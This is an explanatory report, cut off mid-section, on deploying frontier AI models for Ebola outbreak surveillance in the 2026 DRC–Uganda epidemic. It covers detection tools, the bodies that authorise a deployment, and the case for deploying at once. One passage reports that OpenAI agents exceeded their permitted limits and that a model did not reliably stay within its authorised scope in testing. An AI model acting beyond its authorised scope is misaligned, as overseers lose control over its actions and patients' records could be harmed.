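# Deploying Advanced AI for Outbreak Surveillance in a Humanitarian Emergency: Pressure, Authorisation and Liability

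## How outbreaks are tracked and what AI does in that work

Outbreak surveillance means noticing unusual illness, finding out what it is, and telling the people who can stop it from spreading. National health ministries do most of it. The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, supports them and watches for threats that may cross borders. Both have long used software to count cases and scan the news. They have recently begun trying large language models, AI systems that read and write text, on desk work that used to need a trained person.

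During a large epidemic, governments, UN bodies, donors and the public may press for the use of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI available at the time, sometimes before anyone has seen how they behave in the field. Some people would deploy them at once, while others would wait for testing to finish or approve them on conditions written beforehand. Much depends on which part of surveillance the model would be used for, because a program that ranks news articles can do far less damage than one that edits a list of patients.

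The main real case is the Ebola outbreak that the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda declared in May 2026. It began in Ituri, a north-eastern DRC province with armed conflict, more than 270,000 displaced people, and gold-rush levels of people moving around its mines. *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1* (Herriman, 2026) reports official Congolese figures of 12,484 confirmed cases and 6,162 deaths.

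### From a rumour to a confirmed outbreak

Suppose four people in a mining village die within a week, after fever and bleeding. A neighbour tells a community health worker, or a local radio station mentions the funerals. Either account is a signal, meaning an unverified report that may indicate an outbreak. Clinics send officials routine case counts for known diseases, but these may miss people who die at home. To find such deaths, officials rely on event-based surveillance, which means looking for outbreaks in rumours, news and field notes.

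Detecting outbreaks on the ground takes a lot of legwork. AP's *Exhausted health workers in Congo struggle to keep up* (2026) reports that surveillance teams in Nizi, one health zone of Ituri, were receiving 60 to 70 alerts a day. One team member described leaving at eight in the morning and coming back around eleven at night or later. Software helps at this step only with information that has already been published or broadcast. WHO's main tool for that is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which scans public information for health threats.

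The next step is triage, because most alarming reports turn out to describe something ordinary or to repeat old news. Software can sort the reports by disease and place and move the irrelevant ones down the list. An analyst then reads the rest and decides which ones justify a phone call or a motorbike trip.

Verification is largely the state's responsibility. WHO raises a signal with the government under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding treaty rules for how states report health threats to WHO and how WHO responds. In our village, a district team would examine the sick, ask who had washed the bodies, and compare the symptoms with the official definition of a suspected case. In an outbreak notice with figures to 21 May, WHO (2026) reported that its expert committee had asked the two affected countries to investigate every alert within 24 hours, keep a register of alerts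 and their status, and report cases to WHO daily. On 21 May the Congolese teams received 84 new alerts and investigated 77. The register, a database, can show which alerts are overdue, but people still have to investigate them in person.

A laboratory then has to identify the disease. Early Ebola looks like malaria or influenza, so health workers take samples and technicians run a PCR test, which detects the genetic material of a virus. In 2026 the first results came back negative because GeneXpert, a widely used automated testing platform, cannot detect Bundibugyo virus, the rare species of Ebola virus behind this outbreak. According to the minutes of a July research meeting, ANRS MIE's *Emergency CORC Filovirus Meeting* (2026), Congo's national biomedical institute (INRB) got positive results with three other tests and needed genetic sequencing to identify the species. Software assembles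 and compares the sequences, but only after a sample has travelled from the village to the laboratory, which in Ituri means crossing a conflict zone.

Once the result is in, epidemiologists assess the risk by asking how far the virus may already have spread, where people are moving, and whether local hospitals can isolate patients safely. Models can project the spread and draw risk maps, and people then decide the rating. In late May, WHO rated the risk very high for the DRC, high for the region and low for the world. If the danger is serious enough, WHO's Director-General may declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alert under the IHR.

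Responders isolate and treat patients, bury the dead safely and follow each contact of a case for 21 days, the longest the virus takes to cause symptoms. Uganda's teams recorded contacts in Go.Data, a contact-tracing program, and data managers in the DRC trained on the tracker in DHIS2, a health-records platform. Both are databases, and neither needs AI. By 21 May the teams in Ituri had listed 1,603 contacts and were following 21% of them. WHO attributed the shortfall to insecurity and restrictions on movement. When a contact falls ill unobserved, the teams next hear of the case as a village rumour and have to start the process again.

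### What EIOS and PDX collect

EIOS processes hundreds of thousands of articles a day from tens of thousands of public online sources, according to WHO's *Collaboration*, a web page on the system's technical projects. It tags each article with topics and extracts details such as place names. For tagging, it has relied on lexical rules, which are lists of words and word patterns in many languages. A rule might label an article "haemorrhagic fever" if it contains one of a dozen terms. These rules are quick and easy to inspect, but they will miss an article about people "bleeding from the gums" if nobody put that phrase on the list.

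WHO and its partners have been working on several additions. Semantic search would compare the meaning of texts as well as their words. An anomaly detector would alert users to unusual changes, and a summariser would condense clusters of articles into one text. WHO is also adapting a UN tool that transcribes radio broadcasts, because in places with little internet access the radio may carry news that is not online.

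WHO and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) developed the core of the system over a long collaboration, and the company Adappt.ai is gradually taking over its maintenance. According to WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*, 120 countries and 30 organisations and networks were using the system by the end of 2025. A WHO release that allAfrica carried in October 2026 gave figures of more than 125 member states, 30 regional and international organisations, and a community of over 4,000 experts.

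The Preparedness Data Exchange (PDX) has a different purpose. WHO's Regional Office for Africa launched it in March 2026 to estimate where an outbreak is likely and how ready a country is to handle one. The launch text, which News Ghana published, lists what it combines:

- risk scores for all kinds of hazard, climate information and media tracking
- laboratory trends and information from emergency operations
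- measures of each country's health workforce, its primary care and the core capacities that the IHR require

Officials can put questions to an AI assistant in plain language, and WHO describes its answers as auditable, with citations to validated WHO datasets. For Ebola, PDX also weighs bushmeat trading, deforestation, population movement and past spillovers from animals, according to WHO Foundation's *Why AI Will Speed up the Next Ebola Response* (2026). The foundation, which raises money for WHO's work, says that PDX cannot diagnose an outbreak. EIOS might pick up a broadcast about the four deaths, and PDX might have scored the district as high-risk before anybody died, but neither could establish that the cause was Ebola.

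In October 2026, at the World Health Summit in Berlin, WHO launched a five-year strategy for its Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence, the Berlin centre that hosts the leadership of EIOS. The goal is that by 2030 every country can detect and understand an emerging health threat within 24 hours of its appearance, a much harder standard than 24 hours from the first report. For comparison, Etien Luc Koua of WHO Africa, in ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), put detection time at two days, down from seven. EIOS is one of five programmes under the strategy. The others cover pathogen sequencing, a network of more than 2,000 modelling and data experts, support for national surveillance systems, and a new initiative on secure data systems and the responsible adoption of AI.

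### A classifier, a drafter and an agent

The tools called "AI for surveillance" fail in different ways, so an approval that makes sense for one could be reckless for another.

The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, has been developing a classifier with WHO to reduce noise in EIOS. The classifier learns from sample articles that analysts have marked as relevant or irrelevant, then gives each new article a relevance score that users can filter by. It could give the only article about the village a low score, so that nobody opens it. That failure would be serious and hard to notice at the time. Still, the classifier handles public text and doesn't alter records or send messages, and its developers can measure in advance how often it misses relevant articles by testing it on articles that analysts have already marked.

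Some language models draft reports from field notes and laboratory results. Their typical error is hallucination, a fluent statement with no basis in the source material. A draft could put eleven cases in the wrong health zone, or report suspected deaths as confirmed, and still read well. A reviewer with the notebooks at hand and time to check them can catch such errors before the report goes out, but finding that time is hard on a fifteen-hour shift. The inputs are also more sensitive than news articles, because field notes can name sick people and everyone they met.

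An AI agent takes actions through software tools. In *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases*, Yang, Shan and colleagues sketch how a group of agents might handle an outbreak. One detects a cluster of posts about severe coughs and dying poultry and checks it against wastewater data, a second runs a transmission simulation, and a third drafts an alert. The paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no field trial. In its scenario, the drafts wait for a human to verify them. If the deployer (the ministry or agency using the system) instead lets the agent send the alert itself, or merge duplicate entries in the contact list, the first human check may come after the action. If the agent wrongly merges the entries of two women with the same name, one of them gets no visits for 21 days.

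That would be unexpected behaviour, meaning an error or action that neither the deployer nor the developer (the company that built the model) had specified or predicted for that use. All three tools can produce it, but an error by the agent may change a record or reach a recipient before anyone reads it.

A frontier model can do all three jobs, which is a large part of what it adds. Older tools need someone to write word lists or label examples for each new task, and often for each language, while a frontier model can start from a written instruction. It can read a field report in mixed languages, pull out the places, dates and counts, answer follow-up questions and write the code for a map. JRC's July 2026 report, *The Digital Health Perspectives*, describes prototypes that use language models to extract structured outbreak data from EIOS text, with several models used together to offset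 one another's mistakes. The report also lists hallucination, opaque reasoning and slow adaptation to new knowledge among the remaining problems.

The model adds no observations of its own, so it misses deaths that nobody wrote down or mentioned on air. Its flexibility also makes it harder to approve. An approver can test a classifier on the single thing it does, but has no comparable list of everything a frontier model might do with a free-text instruction and access to a database.

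### The Bundibugyo outbreak of 2026

Bundibugyo virus had caused two earlier outbreaks, in Uganda in 2007 and in the DRC in 2012, and killed roughly 30% to 50% of patients. There is no approved vaccine or treatment for it.

The presumed first case fell ill on 25 April 2026 but was almost certainly not the first person to catch the virus. WHO's Africa director said in August that sequencing placed the start of the outbreak in February, and that health workers had misdiagnosed some early cases as malaria or typhoid (Semafor, *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says*, 2026).

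The date WHO received the alert is less certain. CASi Labs (2026) says WHO was alerted on 5 May to an unexplained and often fatal illness in the Mongbwalu health zone, but its analysis is a weak source for the date. Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Update on Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak* (2026) reports only that severe illness and deaths among health workers and residents raised a signal in early May. Four health workers at Mongbwalu's hospital died within four days.

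Laboratory confirmation came on 14 May according to WHO's notice, or on 15 May according to WHO Africa. WHO called the interval since 25 April a "four-week detection gap", although its own dates are 19 days apart. Counted from February, the gap was about three months. The DRC declared the outbreak on 15 May. The same day, Uganda confirmed a case in a traveller from the DRC who had died in a Kampala hospital on 14 May.

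The better evidence dates the PHEIC to 17 May, although WHO's late-May notice and WHO Africa both give 16 May. The formal determination, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), is dated 17 May, and WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives the same date. In briefing remarks that WHO (2026) published on 20 May, the Director-General said he had made the declaration "Early on Sunday", which was 17 May. The earlier date may come from the case counts in the determination, which are from 16 May.

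Langtree's *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates* (2026) records that by 30 July the outbreak had become the largest in the DRC's history. It had reached six provinces by late August, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and eight by mid-November, according to a later notice in the same series (2026). Confirmed totals for the DRC rose as follows.

| Date (2026) | Confirmed cases | Deaths among them | Source |
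|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | 83 | 9 | WHO |
| 10 June | 676 | 136 | Harvard Humanitarian Initiative |
| 16 July | 2,124 | 823 | ANRS MIE |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | WHO |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | WHO |
| 1 December | 12,484 | 6,162 | Herriman |

Uganda finished with 20 cases and two deaths. Langtree dates the end of Uganda's outbreak to 28 July, which is hard to reconcile with the ANRS MIE minutes, which record a 42-day countdown starting only on 16 July. Kenya later recorded nine cases and Nigeria one, according to European data in The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026), and by mid-November both had begun countdowns.

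UN agencies and Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, said in a joint statement that responders in the DRC had brought most of the early centres under control, including Mongbwalu (allAfrica, *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak*, 2026). Yet the country was still finding 400 to 500 new cases a week, and WHO renewed the PHEIC on 18 November. Later that month, in *Congo’s Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak*, Reuters described the epidemic as the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record and not yet under control, and reported that only 15% of new cases came from contacts already known to the authorities.

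Several AI systems had a part in the response:

- WHO's Africa office used PDX. On 15 May, according to the WHO Foundation, the platform put the probability of spillover into Uganda at 80%.
- WHO's Africa office, INRB and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, took part in work with Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic. Antena 3's *Cum ajută Inteligența Artificială în lupta cu bolile grave*, relaying Euronews and Anthropic, describes its use on health workers' digitised notebooks and reports. WHO Africa's emergencies director says that a situation report now takes an hour instead of a day.
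- CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, spoke of AI tools that compare the locations of cases with areas of conflict. Akwagyiram (2026), in *How AI is helping fight the latest Ebola outbreak*, quotes him without naming a product or its users.
- The makers of LOVS, an outbreak mapping and forecasting tool, got it running about a week after confirmation. They wrote part of the code with Claude and with OpenAI's Codex, according to Apolitical.

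Governments were using EIOS daily before the outbreak began, but none of these accounts traces the first alert to it. They also don't describe any AI agent that changed a live case database or sent alerts on its own authority.

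## Who asks for an AI system in an outbreak and who must approve it

Before an AI agent can access a live case database, someone must request it and several bodies must approve it. These approvals form the authorisation chain, and each body is responsible for its own decision. In a humanitarian emergency, the chain usually includes WHO, the government of the affected country, the agency that buys or accepts the system, and the developer. The rules don't clearly make any of them responsible for deciding whether the model is safe for its task in that particular outbreak, so a system could pass every check without anyone having assessed this.

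### Declarations, appeals and free offers

Most of the documented pressure in 2026 took the form of urgency, money or offers of help, and hardly any of it was a request for a named model.

An emergency declaration creates urgency without mentioning technology. When WHO (2026) declared the PHEIC in May, one reason it gave was that countries needed to work together to understand the extent of the outbreak and coordinate surveillance. Ministries and donors could infer that existing surveillance was falling behind, which would make them receptive to anyone offering something faster. The temporary recommendations that WHO issued five days later call for alert registers, contact lists, surveillance teams in every affected health zone and more laboratory capacity, but they name no AI tool. When WHO (2026) updated its recommendations in late November, it put better security and faster research in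 the headline.

On 5 June WHO and Africa CDC launched a joint plan to raise $518 million for the six months to November. WHO had released $3.9 million from its own contingency fund by 20 May. The Straits Times' *WHO announces $668 million six-month plan to fight Ebola* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, quotes WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, as saying that "we are still playing catch-up". The launch text, which appears in Africa Global Village's *Africa CDC and WHO launch joint continental Ebola response plan* (2026), lists surveillance, laboratories, research and logistics among the things to pay for, but doesn't mention AI. A surveillance budget can pay for software, but nothing in the text suggests that anyone planned to spend it on a frontier model.

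A separate donation appeal, WHO Foundation's *Prepare, Predict, Act*, does use AI as a selling point. It credits WHO's "AI-enabled data surveillance" with warning Uganda that the disease might spill over and enabling the authorities to trace contacts and take preventive action. A fundraiser's account of its own cause is weak evidence that the warning made the difference. The appeal may still affect later decisions, because an agency that has raised money by promoting its AI will find it awkward to announce that it has switched the AI off.

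The pressure grew with the case count. In mid-August, *Exhausted Health Workers in DR Congo Struggle to Keep Up* (Bagalwa and Banchereau, 2026) reported that 60% to 70% of new cases were people nobody had been monitoring as contacts. The UN's humanitarian chief had just announced another $30.5 million. A model that promised to find the missing contacts would understandably appeal to officials reading those figures. But no model would have fixed the pay problem that the article also describes. A treatment centre in Nizi closed temporarily because its staff went on strike, and a surveillance worker there said they had gone unpaid for more than three months.

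Shrinking budgets also add to the pressure to adopt AI, and they will outlast the emergency. Akwagyiram argues that AI is a cost-effective way to soften the effects of deep cuts in Western aid, particularly the closure of the US aid agency USAID. Good publicity adds to the pressure too. In its summary of the work with Claude, Euronews' *La IA optimiza la respuesta contra el ébola en la RDC* (2026) puts the time saved on situation reports first and experts' warnings about opacity and risk last, so a minister in another country may remember only the time saved.

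Companies also make offers, sometimes before anyone has asked. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a partnership on 14 May, with a joint commitment of $200 million over four years in grants, Claude usage credits and technical support. The DRC declared the outbreak a day later, so Ebola cannot have prompted the partnership. The partners plan to engage health ministries on using data for several purposes, including outbreak detection. Anthropic will also build connectors, which give Claude direct access to other platforms and tools. An agent would need such a connector, with the right permissions, to edit a health database.

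The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million* compares Anthropic's deal with a $50 million agreement that OpenAI and the same foundation announced in January. Credits make a trial cheap for a ministry, but when they run out, it has to start paying or rebuild its tools around something else.

Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic shows how an AI company's offer can make it easier to start a use that nobody has yet discussed. Under a three-year memorandum, Anthropic provides credits and training, and developer teams across the government use Claude and its coding tool. Anthropic lists the health goals as eliminating cervical cancer and reducing malaria and maternal mortality. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI* adds newborn deaths and stresses "strong country ownership". Neither account mentions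 outbreak tracking. But if Ebola reached Rwanda, government developers would already have the accounts and training to build a surveillance tool, and they might see no reason to seek new approval.

A health ministry could also ask a developer directly for a model, and a donor could make using one a condition of a grant. No clear example of either has emerged from the Ebola response. INRB, a state institute, took part in the work with Claude, so a public body was evidently willing, but its participation doesn't show who proposed the work. A donor may not need to set a formal condition. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Gates Foundation contributes programme design as well as grants. A funder that designs a programme can include a particular model in it from the start.

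There is no known case of WHO or another UN body formally requesting a frontier model that its developer was withholding. This is weak evidence that no such request has been made, since an agency would probably ask in private.

### What each body checks

| Body | What it checks | What an emergency lets it skip |
|---|---|---|
| WHO, under the IHR | Whether a threat is real and needs an international response | Convening experts before it declares a PHEIC |
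| The affected state | Whether the system may run there and use patients' records | Usually the consent of each patient |
| The UN agency that obtains the system | The supplier, the price and conflicts of interest | Competitive bidding and some of the vetting of partners |
| The same agency, under the UN's AI principles | Purpose, proportionality and human oversight | Nothing, but no outside body enforces them |
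| The developer | Whether to release the model, and to whom | Any internal rule it chooses to relax |

### WHO's powers and the declaration of May 2026

WHO does not need a government's permission to monitor the news for signs of an outbreak. Article 9 of the International Health Regulations allows it to consider reports from unofficial sources. This is the legal basis for EIOS, its system for monitoring open sources, and a language model could do some of that reading without any change to the treaty. Before acting on such a report, WHO must consult the state concerned and try to get the report verified. Under Article 10, the state has 24 hours to send at least an initial reply. If the state declines WHO's offer to assess the event together, WHO can share what it knows with other countries when the danger is great enough.

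WHO's powers under the IHR don't include installing software in a ministry or opening a country's line list (the table with one row per patient) without the government's agreement. Better software can therefore help WHO send a ministry more questions, but the ministry still has to find people to answer them.

The Director-General decides whether to declare a PHEIC, following the procedure in Article 12. He first consults the government of the affected country. If they agree, he then asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts for its views on what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, he must ask the committee whether to declare a PHEIC. Until 2026, Directors-General always convened the committee before declaring a PHEIC, although the treaty doesn't require this when the government agrees.

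Tedros reversed the usual order by declaring the emergency before the committee met. He consulted the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda, then made the declaration early on 17 May under the paragraph of Article 12 that covers agreement with the affected states, citing the need for urgent action. The committee met on 19 May and endorsed the decision. WHO and Health Policy Watch both described this sequence as a first. Judging by the date of the meeting, it saved about two days.

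WHO took an emergency decision, had experts review it two days later, and stayed within its rules. This is a useful precedent for anyone who wants to deploy AI quickly. A ministry could likewise propose switching on an AI system now and having specialists examine it by the end of the week.

The comparison has limits because the committee was reviewing a judgement about an epidemic, and its members knew how to assess the evidence, which was laboratory-confirmed cases in two countries. WHO has no equivalent committee under the IHR for examining an untested AI agent at two days' notice, and two days of field use would reveal little about rare failures. WHO could also have ended a mistaken declaration, but if an agent dropped people from a contact list during those two days, some might already have fallen ill at home and infected their families.

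A PHEIC also doesn't approve any technology. It leads to temporary recommendations, which don't bind states. In the May recommendations, WHO was cautious even about laboratory equipment that the response badly needed. Countries could consider a new near-patient test, provided its performance was validated against the existing standard. WHO also asked for urgent head-to-head studies to "validate or invalidate" Radione, a PCR platform that laboratories were already using in the field.

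That second request concerns tools used before anyone is sure how well they work, a situation that will be familiar with AI. The recommendations include no matching request for software, even though they rely on three lists (of alerts, cases and contacts) in which a software error could do real harm. WHO has an emergency approval procedure for medicines, vaccines and diagnostic tests, but not for surveillance software.

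### The affected state's consent

The affected state has the strongest claim to decide. WHO recommends that each affected country coordinate the response from an emergency operations centre, under its head of state or another government authority. The health ministry normally controls the line list and the contact list, so an outside agency needs its permission before connecting a system to them. In May, according to WHO, the Congolese response was setting up a coordination meeting on surveillance and digital health to harmonise its platforms. Such a meeting would be a sensible place to decide which programs can read or change which records, and who can disconnect them.

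The ministry's permission isn't enough by itself when a system uses personal data. Article 45 of the IHR requires states to keep identifiable health information confidential, as their national law provides. They may use it where essential to manage a public health risk, but the data must be accurate, relevant and no more extensive than the purpose requires, and they mustn't keep it longer than necessary. The DRC's 2023 Digital Code and Uganda's 2019 Data Protection and Privacy Act also treat health data as sensitive and put conditions on sending personal data abroad.

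An emergency mostly affects the need for consent. A contact tracer can't wait for a signed form from everyone a patient met, and public health law generally doesn't expect it. The other duties remain, and using a frontier model makes several of them harder to meet. Most such models run on the developer's servers or on rented ones, often in another country, so a ministry that uploads a field notebook may be exporting its data. According to Antena 3, the notebooks used in the work with Claude covered who had fallen ill, whom they had been in contact with, and where they had been before learning of the infection. In a place with armed groups and widespread hostility to the Ebola response, a leak of this information could get someone hurt.

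A ministry can reduce the problem by removing names before it uploads any records, although in a small village an age, an occupation and a date of death may be enough to identify a person. It can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, which keeps the records in the country but may mean using a weaker model.

Developers need much less from the state if their systems use only published information. LOVS, the outbreak mapping tool, grew out of a prototype that used publicly available data such as academic articles, weather records and population movements. The developers of such a tool might never need to approach a ministry, unless they want the ministry to act on the results.

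### When a UN agency buys or accepts the system

A UN agency must follow procurement rules when it buys an AI system. The UN Secretariat's rules require value for money, fairness and transparency, effective international competition, and attention to the organisation's interests. Officials can set aside formal competition and negotiate with one supplier in a case of "exigency", an urgent need that poor planning didn't cause and that would lead to serious harm if not met immediately. WHO has its own financial rules and emergency procedures, which also allow faster purchasing.

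An Ebola epidemic would probably meet the test for exigency, and skipping the tender may not lose much, since only a handful of companies sell frontier models. The bigger weakness is that buyers compare suppliers, prices and technical offers against a written specification. They will check how a model behaves when a field report is garbled or two patients share a name only if the specification includes this, and a rushed buyer may copy the specification from the supplier's brochure.

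When a company offers free credits, there may be no tender because WHO isn't buying anything. WHO instead applies its Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which its member states adopted in 2016 and which covers contributions in kind as well as cash. Staff must carry out due diligence on the company and assess the risks of working with it, including conflicts of interest and the danger that the company will use WHO's name to promote itself. However, the framework lets the Director-General apply its procedures flexibly when responding to an acute public health event. The main check on a free offer can therefore be loosened in an emergency, when the company's reputation has most to gain from the offer.

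Whether or not it pays for an AI system, a UN agency is also expected to follow the *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System*, which the heads of the UN organisations endorsed in 2022. The ten principles contain no general exception for emergencies. An agency should have a defined purpose for using AI and show that the use is necessary and proportionate. It should protect privacy, keep people in control, be able to explain what the system does and accept responsibility for the results. As a rule, it must not hand over life-and-death decisions to an AI system.

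The last of these principles matters more in contact tracing than it may seem to. WHO's recommendations accept that teams may have to give priority to the contacts at highest risk. In late May the teams in Ituri were reaching about a fifth of the contacts on their list. If a model had ranked that list, the people near the bottom would probably have received no visit, and some of them might have been infected. Although a ranking is formally only a suggestion, it comes close to being the decision when teams can reach so few people. A responsible reading of the principle would therefore have a person review the order, with enough time and information to change it.

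The principles are also the closest thing in the chain to a review of the AI itself. However, they don't create a body that must approve each system in advance, and a patient can't enforce them in court. Their effect depends on each organisation's internal procedures and on whether someone there is willing to delay a popular project.

### The developer's veto

A developer can stop a deployment without first hearing objections from anyone. The IHR bind states and do not require a company to supply a ministry or a UN agency. If the model runs on servers the developer controls, the developer can also restrict what customers do with it, change it, or withdraw it after everyone else has approved it. Any serious approval should therefore specify the model version, because a ministry that tested one version in June may be using another in August.

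OpenAI used this power in three ways in September 2026. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow within days. Axios reported that it kept the model's full hacking capabilities for a small group of testers. The Associated Press reported that by 25 September OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after incidents in which its agents exceeded their permitted limits. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October.

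GPT-6.1 Astra was reportedly still shelved in early October, with OpenAI planning to resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, concerned cyberattacks, so they would not have affected a health ministry that wanted to summarise field notes.

The reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is much more relevant to an outbreak. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An approver would need assurance that an agent will stay within its scope before giving it write access to a contact list. If a government had pleaded for the model, arguing that people were dying, OpenAI could have made an exception, and no outside rule of outbreak response would have specified what it should require in return.

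The developer's veto is also an incomplete safeguard. A developer tests for dangers it can anticipate across millions of users, and it may know nothing about Congolese health zones or the spelling of Lendu surnames. Its decision to release a model is no evidence that the model can keep an accurate contact list. Once a company has published a model's weights, anybody with suitable computers can keep running the model even if the company later withdraws its approval.

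### What EU law would require

European law is relevant because some of the work on EIOS happens in Europe, at the JRC, the Robert Koch Institute and WHO's Berlin hub. The EU AI Act covers systems that companies sell or organisations use in the EU, and it can also apply to systems elsewhere if someone uses their output in the EU. A Congolese ministry that runs a model for its own teams in Ituri would not be covered by the Act. WHO's position is less clear because it has immunity from legal process.

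The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, and outbreak surveillance isn't one of them. A program that sorts news articles or drafts a situation report would therefore normally escape those duties. Several neighbouring uses do appear on the list:

- assessing, for a public authority, the health risk posed by a person who enters the EU or intends to
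- triaging patients in emergency healthcare
- setting priorities for the dispatch of emergency services, including medical aid
- evaluating, for a public authority, who is eligible for essential public services, including healthcare

A change of instructions can move a general-purpose model from an unlisted use to a listed one. Summarising Ebola reports from Ituri is unlisted, while scoring individual passengers at Brussels airport for a border authority is listed. Whether ranking contacts for home visits is listed is debatable, since it depends on whether a tracing team counts as an emergency service. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile individuals. Software that helps diagnose patients may also be high-risk through the EU's rules on medical devices.

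A high-risk system normally has to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before anyone puts it into service. Under the emergency derogation in Article 46, a national market surveillance authority may allow a system to be used before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons that include protecting people's life and health. The permission is temporary and covers only that country, and the assessment has to continue in the meantime. The authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, including those on accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

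An even faster track applies when there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life. Law enforcement and civil protection authorities may start using a system at once and request permission during or after its use, without undue delay. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and discard all the results. Health ministries aren't named, so a ministry would have to show that it counts as a civil protection authority. Discarding the results would also be only a partial remedy in an outbreak, because a bad ranking may already have delayed visits to sick contacts.

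None of these duties applied during the first months of the Ebola epidemic, and none applies yet. The duties for Annex III uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Until those dates, an agency in the EU doesn't need Article 46 to put a high-risk system into service, because it has no conformity assessment to postpone. Data protection law already applies to any patient records the agency uses.

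## The case for deploying at once

If an agency rushes out an AI system that then fails, someone will have to explain why, but probably nobody will have to explain a delay during which the outbreak grows, because no one can identify the patients the tool would have found sooner. Supporters of immediate deployment think this makes officials too cautious. They argue that refusing or postponing a useful tool is also a decision about other people's lives, and that whoever makes it should have to defend it.

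People are sometimes blamed for delay. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *WHO responds to criticism over Ebola response*, a French publication quoted US Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that WHO was late to identify the outbreak, and WHO defended its response. But his complaint was about detection, and there is no known case of an official being held accountable for turning down an AI tool.

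Several people and bodies involved in the response have argued for speed or spoken well of AI, but none is on record as wanting an untested frontier model deployed at once. The WHO Foundation wrote that "Delays cost lives", referring to the time between first symptoms and laboratory confirmation. The foundation presents PDX as a way to act on warnings sooner, but it has an interest in saying so because it raises funds and convenes corporate donors. WHO's Africa director, Mohamed Yakub Janabi, told AP in August that "the virus is ahead of us", but did not propose any software. CEPI's Richard Hatchett was positive about AI, but admitted to Akwagyiram that "we're kind of learning in real time". The statement "we need to be faster" in CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) was about vaccines.

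The closest thing to an outright call for deployment comes from a closed meeting of doctors, epidemiologists, economists and AI engineers at the 78th World Health Assembly. Think Global Health reports that they concluded governments should stop patching broken systems and start deploying frontier technologies such as AI, because "The cost of inaction is too high". But they also wanted privacy guardrails and secure test environments.

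### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that cases double every 14 days, and that a faster tool lets responders start controlling the outbreak five days earlier. Five days is 5/14 of a doubling, so the number of cases at that point would be 2^(−5/14), or about 78%, of what it would otherwise have been, a reduction of about 22%. If there would have been 1,000 cases, there would instead be about 780. With almost half of confirmed patients dying, as in the DRC, that would prevent about a hundred deaths. Later infections can be traced back to these cases, so if control then works equally well, the rest of the outbreak should also be about 22% smaller.

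The five days are an assumption. They happen to match the fall in detection time that WHO Africa's Etien Luc Koua claimed in ICT&amp;health, but he credited epidemic intelligence in general rather than a frontier model.

The doubling time is also an assumption, and early in the outbreak the real one was probably shorter. In mid-June, CEPI (2026) said that confirmed cases had doubled in ten days. That doubling time would raise the saving to 29%, though some of the increase in confirmed cases may have come from laboratories testing more samples. By November the outbreak was growing by a fairly steady 400 to 500 cases a week, so starting control five days earlier would have prevented roughly 290 to 360 cases, or about 3% of the total. The argument is therefore strongest in the first weeks, when people also know least about how a new tool behaves in that outbreak.

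A bigger assumption is that earlier information leads to earlier control. Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026), in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, show how much depends on this assumption. Their team at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) simulated outbreaks that each began with one infected person. They kept those that matched an assumed number of deaths by 24 May, then simulated isolating a fixed share of patients from that day on. Assuming a higher death toll is roughly equivalent to starting isolation later in the outbreak.

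| Deaths assumed by 24 May | Patients isolated | Simulations with at least 10,000 cases by 22 August |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 6% |
| 200 | 70% | 42% |
| 50 | 20% | 85% |

The first two rows support the case for speed, because they show that starting late does great harm when isolation works. But the third row shows that starting early doesn't make up for isolating few patients. An AI system that raises the alarm five days sooner helps little if there is no team to send or no bed for the patient.

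The same arithmetic applies when a tool wastes time. If a bad ranking sends teams to the wrong villages and delays them by five days, there will be about 28% more cases when control begins. A tool that will either gain or lose five days lowers the expected number of cases as long as the chance of a loss is below about 44%, so it needn't be especially reliable. This calculation leaves out harms other than delay, such as a leaked list of patients, and assumes that the losses are no bigger than the gains.

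### Fewer people to do the work

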